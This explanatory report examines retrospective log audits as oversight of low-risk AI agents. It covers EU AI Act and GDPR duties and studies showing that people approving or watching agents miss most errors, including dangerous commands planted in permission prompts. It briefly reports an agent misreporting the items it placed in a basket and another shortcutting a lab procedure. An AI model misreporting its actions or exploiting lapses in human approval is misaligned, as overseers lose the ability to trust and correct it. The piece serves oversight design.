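# Retrospective audit as human oversight of low-risk AI agents, and when real-time oversight is disproportionate

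## What is retrospective oversight of an AI agent?

Under retrospective oversight, an AI agent acts without a person approving or watching each step, and people check its work afterwards. They read records of its actions, track its performance from month to month and test it. When they find a fault, they repair what harm they can and change the agent to prevent the fault from recurring. Organisations have the most freedom to choose between this and closer supervision for agents that the EU's AI Act does not class as high-risk, because the Act's article on human oversight covers only high-risk systems.

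An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and uses tools to pursue it, for instance by sending messages, changing records or issuing refunds. According to Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, a language model usually interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan through software tools, memory and outside services. The person who sets the goal therefore leaves the agent some judgment about how to do the task. Anyone who checks the work has to ask both whether the result is right and whether the agent reached it in an acceptable way. The evidence for both is the log, the software's record of what the agent received, did and produced. The part of the log that covers one task is called a trace.

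A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent handles 2,500 conversations a week, answering questions about orders and issuing refunds of up to €50. When a customer writes that a mug arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, refunds €18 and sends a confirmation. The retailer could have an employee approve each refund before the agent issues it. It could have a supervisor follow the conversations on a screen, ready to stop a refund that looks wrong. Or it could let the agent run and have someone read a selection of its traces every Friday.

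### Gates, switches and timing

People usually describe these options as having a human "in" or "on" the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that this spatial metaphor hides what matters, the person's causal contribution. They define a person as in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but they can step in to prevent, modify or override an output, or to alter the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

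Requiring human approval and allowing a human veto can look almost alike. On an established scale of automation levels, the computer at level 5 acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. This is one more step up in machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind. If the retailer's employee goes to lunch, a system that waits for approval pays no refunds, while one with a veto window pays all of them.

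A compulsory sign-off is therefore also a gate, even when the person gives it without looking. An employee who clicks "approve" all day without reading is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. Baum and Laux call someone a human overseer only if they are on the loop, systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define.

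A person on the loop can act at three times. In synchronous involvement, the person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene immediately. In asynchronous involvement, the person reviews its operation periodically, through daily logs or weekly audits, and changes its future behaviour by adjusting settings or ordering retraining. In anticipatory involvement, the person sets constraints and limits of authority before the system operates, then revises them based on what it did. The retailer's €50 cap counts as anticipatory involvement if someone can revise it, and as ordinary design if nobody can.

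Human involvement is synchronous if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, and asynchronous otherwise, regardless of how much time passes. If the retailer holds the day's refunds until six o'clock and then sends all those an employee hasn't struck from the list, the review is synchronous, "with latency" as Baum and Laux put it, even though some refunds have waited nine hours. (If no refund could go out without the employee's signature, their rule on sign-offs would make the employee a gate.) If the refunds instead go out instantly and the employee reads each trace three minutes later, the review is asynchronous because the money has already gone.

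Real-time oversight is human supervision that can stop or change an action before it takes effect, whether by approval or by live monitoring. In its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, likewise describes real-time oversight as the period when an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. The paper considers this potentially the most consequential stage, and mentions audits after the decision as another point where people can exercise judgment.

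These categories apply to individual decisions, so one product may fall into several. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can at most adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand.

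### Competing names for the same review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses can be used as training data. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop types. A Human Rights Watch briefing (2013) describes an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force without any human input or interaction.

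Some guides for businesses have since applied the label "human-out-of-the-loop" to agents that people do check. Tech Jacks Solutions uses it for autonomous execution followed by log analysis and periodic audits, and Roval AI's *Adaptive human oversight* uses it for full autonomy with periodic audit review. Baum and Laux place the same reviewer on the loop, asynchronously, because the reviewer can change what the process does next. The guides' label is accurate for a single action, since nobody can stop the refund that the agent is paying now. But it groups an agent that someone audits every week with one that nobody ever checks, which makes it much less useful for judging an oversight arrangement.

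"Over the loop" is no clearer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to mean setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, report that it is also used for people with power over a system's goals and constraints, and they connect it with limits that people set in advance. The plainest term is probably "human after the loop", which chiefmartec's *Not all humans in the loop are equal* uses for people who audit an agent's outcomes and improve how it operates.

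Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, also speak of a human after the loop, but they focus on distinguishing "control" from "oversight". Drawing on management research, they reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, so a spending cap is control. They use "oversight" for either review after the fact, which would include reading an agent's traces every Friday, or a function of policy and governance. Oversight serves to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to avoid them. The distinction is less strict than these definitions suggest, since they also recognise an "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and triggers control when something looks wrong.

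They also concede that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A quality inspector on an automated production line may count as separate oversight of the line or as part of a larger system with a human in the loop. The retailer could describe its agent and its Friday reader either way without changing when the refund leaves the account.

### What an audit can and cannot change

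A retrospective audit can change how an agent handles later cases, and it sometimes allows people to repair harm in the case under review, but it cannot prevent that harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which catch some fraudulent payments as they happen and discover others later, but still in time to reverse them. Where people can correct errors afterwards without too much expense or difficulty, a system may not need live supervision.

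Retrospective oversight depends largely on the reviewer being able to recognise a failure soon enough and having some means of undoing it or limiting its consequences. The retailer can pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused, but it cannot recall a message that disclosed one customer's address to another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a related point, calling it "notification rather than control" when an agent consults a person only after an irreversible step.

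Detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and its discovery by a person, matters as much as the reviewer's skill because it determines how many people the fault affects. Suppose a change to the retailer's policy text introduces a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred, or 25 a week. If the first review after the change catches the fault, up to 25 customers get a wrong result under weekly review and up to 100 under four-weekly review. If the fault causes the agent to pay refunds that customers aren't owed, the cap limits the direct loss to €1,250 and €5,000 respectively.

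Manheim and Homewood see three uses for retrospective oversight even when the damage can't be repaired. It gives managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, helps keep a failure from recurring, and can warn other firms. All three depend on honest disclosure, and firms have an incentive to hide failures or not to look hard for them.

Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour, with collaborators, students and journalists who are entitled to know different things. She would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved every reply, but if she reviewed only aggregate patterns, she would miss much of what she cares about, such as a single reply that revealed something confidential. They conclude that she should specify rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect logs after each engagement and refine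 the specification.

The objection is strong against audits that rely on summary figures but weaker when a reviewer reads individual traces and can see that the agent revealed something shared in confidence, though only after the reply has been sent. The remedy proposed with the objection also includes inspection afterwards, so it supports combining audits with preset limits more than it supports replacing audits.

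### The audit cycle

An audit works only as part of a repeating cycle. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight in general as a feedback loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects of the intervention. When people review an agent through its logs, the loop has six tasks: record, select, judge, repair, change the agent, and check that the change worked.

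Retrospective oversight starts with recording, because reviewers cannot audit what the software did not keep. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifies that this kind of review needs a record of actions, not only predictions. For the broken mug, a usable record includes the customer's message, the order data that the agent retrieved, the policy text in force that day, the refund and the reply. Without the order data, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent misread the data or the order system supplied the wrong data. Passi and Singh warn against filling such gaps by asking the agent to explain itself afterwards, since these explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect.

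Someone then selects which traces to read, because reading all 2,500 each week would bring back much of the labour that the agent was meant to save. A random sample gives an estimate of the fault rate, the share of cases that contain a given error. Selecting suspicious cases, such as refunds close to the cap or conversations that ended in a complaint, usually finds more faults per hour of reading but is little help in estimating how common they are.

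The reviewer judges a trace against a standard, which has to cover the agent's procedure as well as its result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The answer fell within the accepted tolerance, and only a review of the procedure exposed the error. The retailer's agent would make a similar error if it refunded the correct €18 after consulting another customer's order.

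To repair a fault, the retailer pays affected customers what it owes them, corrects the record, and tells them what went wrong. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of the reach of supervision, calculated by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers read 10% of conversations, recognise 80% of the faults in them and can put right half of those, the product is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 4%. At that rate, if there are 25 faulty conversations in a week, the retailer repairs one. It can do much better if it searches the unread logs for the same fault each time reviewers find one.

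Changing the agent may mean rewriting its instructions, correcting the policy text, withdrawing a tool, lowering the cap or suspending the agent for one kind of request. Some remedies are outside the retailer's control. The AI Act distinguishes the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, from the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it. A retailer that buys its agent can usually edit the instructions but may have to ask the provider to change the underlying model.

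The last step, checking that the change worked, is the easiest for organisations to leave out. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI learning assistant served 159 students. Each week, every tutor read anonymised logs of at least five conversations and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The feedback was used to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students.

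The researchers improved the tutors' software by adding a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share cases with colleagues. The tutors welcomed both but still doubted whether their corrections made any difference. Faas and colleagues attribute this doubt to the missing connection between the tutors' interventions and the assistant's later behaviour, which no interface could supply. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so reviewers elsewhere might feel differently. But the retailer would have the same structural problem. It would not know whether its edits had corrected the agent until someone reran the failed cases and checked the following weeks' logs for the old fault.

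## What does the EU AI Act require for agents that are not high-risk?

For an AI agent outside the high-risk category, the EU AI Act requires no log, human oversight or audit. The agent's provider usually has to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and both the provider and the deployer have to support their staff's understanding of AI. A retailer that has someone read its agent's traces every Friday does so by choice, or because another law or a contract requires it. But if the agent's task changes, the agent can become high-risk, and logs and human oversight are then compulsory.

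### Categories and their customary names

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including most uses of emotion recognition at work. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if the systems meet strict requirements. Article 50 imposes transparency duties for certain other systems, including those that communicate directly with people. The Act imposes hardly any requirements on most remaining systems.

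People usually call systems under Article 50 "limited-risk" and the rest "minimal-risk", but the Act defines neither term. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe Article 50 systems as "posing transparency risks".

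A high-risk system can also have duties under Article 50, so "limited-risk" is safest as shorthand for a system that Article 50 covers and Article 6 does not. The high-risk category covers certain products and listed uses, so an agent outside it may still be able to cause severe harm.

### What high-risk systems must have

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The article lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, so the provider of an agent for any other use has to work out what to record.

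Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough for weekly or four-weekly review, but a deployer who discovers a fault after eight months may find that the earliest logs are gone.

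Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check whether it still complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplified the Act and postponed parts of it, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

An organisation could meet much of this through retrospective audit. Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to satisfy that way.

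### Could an audit alone satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people.

The wording on the period of use leaves room for audits. An agent that runs all year is in use all year, so someone who reads its traces every Friday is overseeing it during that period. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Legislators specified prior approval for remote biometric identification, where paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border control uses. Paragraph 3, which activeMind.legal's *Article 14* reproduces,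 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A deployer could therefore argue for lighter supervision where errors are small and easy to reverse.

Paragraph 4 is the main obstacle to using retrospective audit as human oversight. It requires the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to monitor the system, to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control. A person who only reads logs can sometimes reverse an output, but they cannot disregard one that has already taken effect or interrupt a malfunction before they read about it.

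The word "commensurate" also counts against relying on audits. It means that oversight must be stronger as risk and autonomy increase, and legislators classified these uses as high-risk because they considered the risk significant. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an audit can prevent harm only in later cases.

Auditing therefore probably does not satisfy Article 14 if nobody can step in between reviews. It might still be the main routine check on a high-risk agent if people could also stop the agent promptly and overturn its decisions before they did lasting damage. For instance, an employer could hold an agent's rejections of job applicants for a day while a recruiter reads them and removes the mistaken ones, though this would be real-time oversight rather than a retrospective audit.

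Article 14 does not apply yet, so no court has had to choose between these readings. In May 2026 the Commission was still planning its guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

For agents that are not high-risk, the most important duty is usually Article 50(1), which requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI. In its transparency guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission applies this duty to agents that can interact with the people instructing them or with anyone else during a task, such as when making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

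The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure goes beyond what Article 50(1) plainly requires, since the article mentions only the fact of interacting with AI. The Commission's reason is that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. This matters more when an agent writes to strangers to arrange a purchase than when a customer opens a chat window on a retailer's website, because the customer can already guess whom the agent represents.

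If a provider does not know in advance whom an agent will meet, the Commission wants the provider to design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. These disclosures are the closest the guidelines come to human oversight of an agent. They tell people that they are dealing with an AI but do not oblige them to check or approve anything.

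The Commission does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions, or calling the system an "assistant", as sufficient notice. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as complaints handling and situations in which people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks.

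Article 50(1) makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission would confine this to cases where there is almost no doubt, which excludes helpdesk chatbots, for example. It is not enough that people generally know chatbots exist, because they may still fail to recognise one.

Human supervision rarely removes the duty to tell customers that they are interacting with an AI. A retailer must still give notice if a supervisor watches the agent's conversations on a screen, or if an employee might review its messages. No notice is necessary if employees properly review AI-drafted replies and send them as the customer's main correspondents, because the customer is then not interacting directly with the AI.

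The provider must design the disclosure, but a retailer can be its own provider. The Commission gives the example of a company that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that buys a finished agent and uses it as supplied is normally only the deployer. A retailer that modifies a bought system, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system.

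Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI produced it. An agent's written replies are generated text, so its provider probably has to mark them unless one of the exceptions applies. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

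### Staff training and voluntary codes

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whatever their risk category. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others operating the systems for them. Under the wording the European Union adopted in July 2026, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and placed an additional burden on smaller ones.

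The new wording of Article 4 still requires organisations to take measures that account for their staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which they will use the system and the people it will affect. The retailer could sensibly teach the Friday reader what a trace contains, how the refund policy works and which kinds of error a plausible reply can conceal. But Article 4 does not require the retailer to have a Friday reader.

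Article 95 requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, under which providers and deployers apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. A single company or a trade association can write a code. A retailer could commit itself to the logging standard of Article 12 and to some form of human oversight, such as audits. The Act does not penalise a company for declining to adopt a code, but a company that advertises one and ignores it may have problems under consumer law.

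### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the main starting date for Article 50 unchanged.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of all AI systems | 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 |
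| Disclose interaction with AI (Article 50(1)) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content (Article 50(2)) | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| Logging, human oversight and deployer monitoring (Articles 12, 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers of systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
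| The same high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of systems that are high-risk under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 12, 14 and 26. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems. Monitoring under Article 72 should in practice start when the other duties do, because the provisions of Article 6 that define those systems do not apply until the later dates.

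High-risk systems lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) An agent put into service in autumn 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for some time. It is hard to predict how long, because companies often replace an agent's underlying model or give it new tools, and either might count as a significant change.

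### Classification by purpose

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), is that it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, a system used solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

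Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count, so an agent that answers employees' questions about the canteen is not high-risk merely because it is used in personnel.

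The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service that forbids recruitment would not exclude that use if the provider's advertisements show the agent ranking candidates.

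The European Commission published this draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not adopted one by early December. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but national authorities are likely to start from them.

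#### Human involvement does not lower the class

The European Commission states in paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft that having a person approve an agent's decisions does not keep the agent out of the high-risk category. Classification under Article 6(2) depends on the system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. Providers must arrange human oversight because a system is high-risk, so they cannot also use it to avoid that classification.

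How much a person is involved may still be evidence of what the system does. If a person makes the whole assessment and the software only organises documents beforehand, this supports the provider's claim that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. Having a person sign off the software's recommendation does not support that claim.

Splitting a high-risk task among several agents does not avoid high-risk classification. Under paragraph 75, the Commission assesses linked systems as a single system if they together serve a high-risk purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The paragraph explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A component can keep a separate classification only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the system outputs that materially influence an individual case.

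This seems the right approach to agents, because their individual steps often look harmless and a provider could describe almost any decision as a series of searches, summaries and messages. But it makes classification harder for a company that assembles agents from several vendors, since the vendors may not know what the combined system is for.

#### The Article 6(3) exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The Commission interprets all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

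- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It may sort school applications by the year of entry, but it may not score them or label some documents as more useful than others.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity. It may flag contradictions in a finished report, but it may not supply a materially different conclusion.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them. It may alert a school to inconsistencies in a teacher's marking, but it may not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review.
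- It performs a preparatory task. It may find the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim, but it may not recommend how to decide the claim.

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasons before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Software that helps people to audit can therefore be high-risk itself. The Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that checks whether recruitment decisions depart from a company's earlier pattern, and in doing so evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The system might otherwise be exempt as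 a check on past decisions, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

### The retail agent, classified twice

The retailer's customer-service agent is not high-risk. It is neither a product that needs a safety assessment nor a safety component of one. The closest area in Annex III is access to essential services, but the uses listed there concern public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, not an €18 refund for a broken mug.

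The retailer's agent interacts directly with customers, so Article 50(1) applies and people would usually call it limited-risk. The retailer or its vendor must ensure that the agent identifies itself as AI at the start of each customer's first conversation. Because the agent handles complaints, it may also need to remind the customer of this during a long exchange, such as one about a broken mug. If the retailer used a similar agent only to match returned parcels with orders in its own database, and that agent had no contact with people and wrote nothing for them to read, Article 50 would probably not apply and the agent would be minimal-risk.

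The €50 cap does not affect this classification. With a cap of €5,000, the agent's errors would cost much more, but it would still not be high-risk. It would fall under Annex III if the retailer let it evaluate customers' creditworthiness to decide who could pay for a €40 lamp in instalments.

If the retailer gave the agent the new task of screening applicants for jobs in its shops, the agent would become high-risk, even though the same software would still read a message, look up a record, compare the details with a written policy and send a reply. Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

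The retailer has several ways of trying to avoid this result, and most of them fail:

- If a recruiter signs every rejection, the agent's purpose is still to screen applicants.
- If one agent extracts details from CVs, another scores them and a third writes to the candidates, the Commission would assess all three together.
- If the agent merely ranks applicants for a recruiter to consider, it is evaluating them, which is neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one. It is probably also profiling, since it judges how well each person is likely to do the job.
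- If the agent only sorts applications by the shop that the applicant named, the retailer could reasonably claim an exemption, provided that the agent does not form part of a larger screening system.

The new task can also change the retailer's legal role. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. A retailer that bought a customer-service agent and turned it into a recruiter would be responsible for the logging capability, the design for human oversight and the monitoring plan. Its vendor would normally have to supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

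The AI Act allows the retailer to use retrospective audit for the refund task. For the screening task, once the high-risk rules apply to the agent, the retailer will have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, have competent people who can intervene while the agent is in use, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

### Why data protection law may still require a person

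The AI Act leaves other law in place. The 2026 amendments kept the rule that the Act does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), apart from two provisions on processing personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR can require human involvement regardless of an agent's category under the AI Act. Article 22 already applies, so a retailer that screens applicants with an agent cannot wait until December 2027 to consider it.

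Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

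In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover the agency that produced the decisive score, which would leave a gap in protection.

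The judgment concerned credit scores, but its reasoning extends to recruitment. If the retailer's agent scores applicants and a recruiter rejects everyone below 60 without reading their applications, the score itself is probably the decision. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Under guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so a recruiter who routinely approves the agent's decisions without reviewing them would not meet the standard. The person must also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

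It is less clear whether Article 22 covers refunds. Being refused €18 is unlikely to affect most customers significantly. But the article sets no minimum sum for a decision with legal effects, and a customer could argue that the refusal concerns a contractual right. The retailer could answer that the customer keeps any legal right to the money, whatever the agent replies. The customer would have a stronger case if the agent closed their account on suspicion of refund fraud.

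Where Article 22 applies, a weekly audit would not satisfy it. The audit comes after the decision, so the decision remains solely automated, and a reviewer who reads a sample may never see an objecting customer's case. If the retailer relies on the contract exception, it needs a way for that customer to reach an employee who can reconsider the refusal and pay the refund. It could do this without anyone watching the agent in real time.

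## How well do people catch errors when they supervise agents in real time?

People who supervise AI agents in real time miss many errors. In two experiments from 2026, people refused 14% of dangerous commands planted among routine ones, and found and fixed 39% of hidden defects in an agent's code. They do better when they face few decisions, know the work and have time to investigate. The realistic alternative to a retrospective audit is therefore supervision that lets many errors through.

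Someone who must approve each action sees every request but gets used to saying yes. Live monitoring fails differently, because the person watching the display can look away and nothing prompts them when an error appears.

### Watching a live display

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points after the first half hour, and because the task took no expertise, the drop reflected a loss of attention.

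A supervisor watching the retailer's agent on a screen would have a similar job. If all 2,500 conversations fell within a 40-hour week, a new one would start about once a minute. If one in a hundred had a fault, a faulty one would appear roughly every hour and a half. The fault would be harder to spot than a double step, because a wrong refund looks like a correct one until someone checks the order and the policy. The supervisor would also have only a few seconds to stop the refund before the money left.

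In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest part of a job and takes away the practice that would prepare them for it. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate, which are mostly routine, and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But operators kept up their skills by doing the routine work. When the machine fails, someone out of practice has to handle an unusual situation, often without having followed what led up to it.

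*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation, other AI tools and users' own accounts. It is reasonable to expect that people who supervise agents will lose skill, but researchers have hardly measured this. The loss also matters more in some jobs than in others. A programmer who stops writing code may lose the ability to judge it, while an employee who has watched an agent for months can probably still compare an €18 refund with a written policy.

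Reliable automation also makes people monitor less. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did several simulated flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. They detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught most failures in either case.

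People who use current agents seldom want to do nothing but monitor them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology company three tasks to run at the same time on Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its browser live and asks for approval before irreversible actions. Eight of them wanted to leave the agent running and do something else. In the completed attempts, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. One participant, who had added side dishes to the pizza order, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the basket held two.

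These figures combine the agent's errors with the participants' failure to notice them, so they are not detection rates. There seems to be much less evidence on watching current agents than on approving their actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people in a minimal "watch mode", where they could observe, approve or veto a web agent's actions. None of the earlier designs it reviewed had been used to examine how people can oversee such an agent on deceptive websites.

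### Approving each action

An approver cannot overlook a request, because the agent waits for an answer, but they can still approve the wrong thing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other available evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which people use the system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

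In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

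Routine approval is a habit that comes from repetition and does not require belief in the system. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Unlike a biased approver, who has considered the suggestion and believes it, a routine approver may not have considered it at all, so better explanations from the agent would do little to help.

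The largest test of routine approval comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the checker let through.

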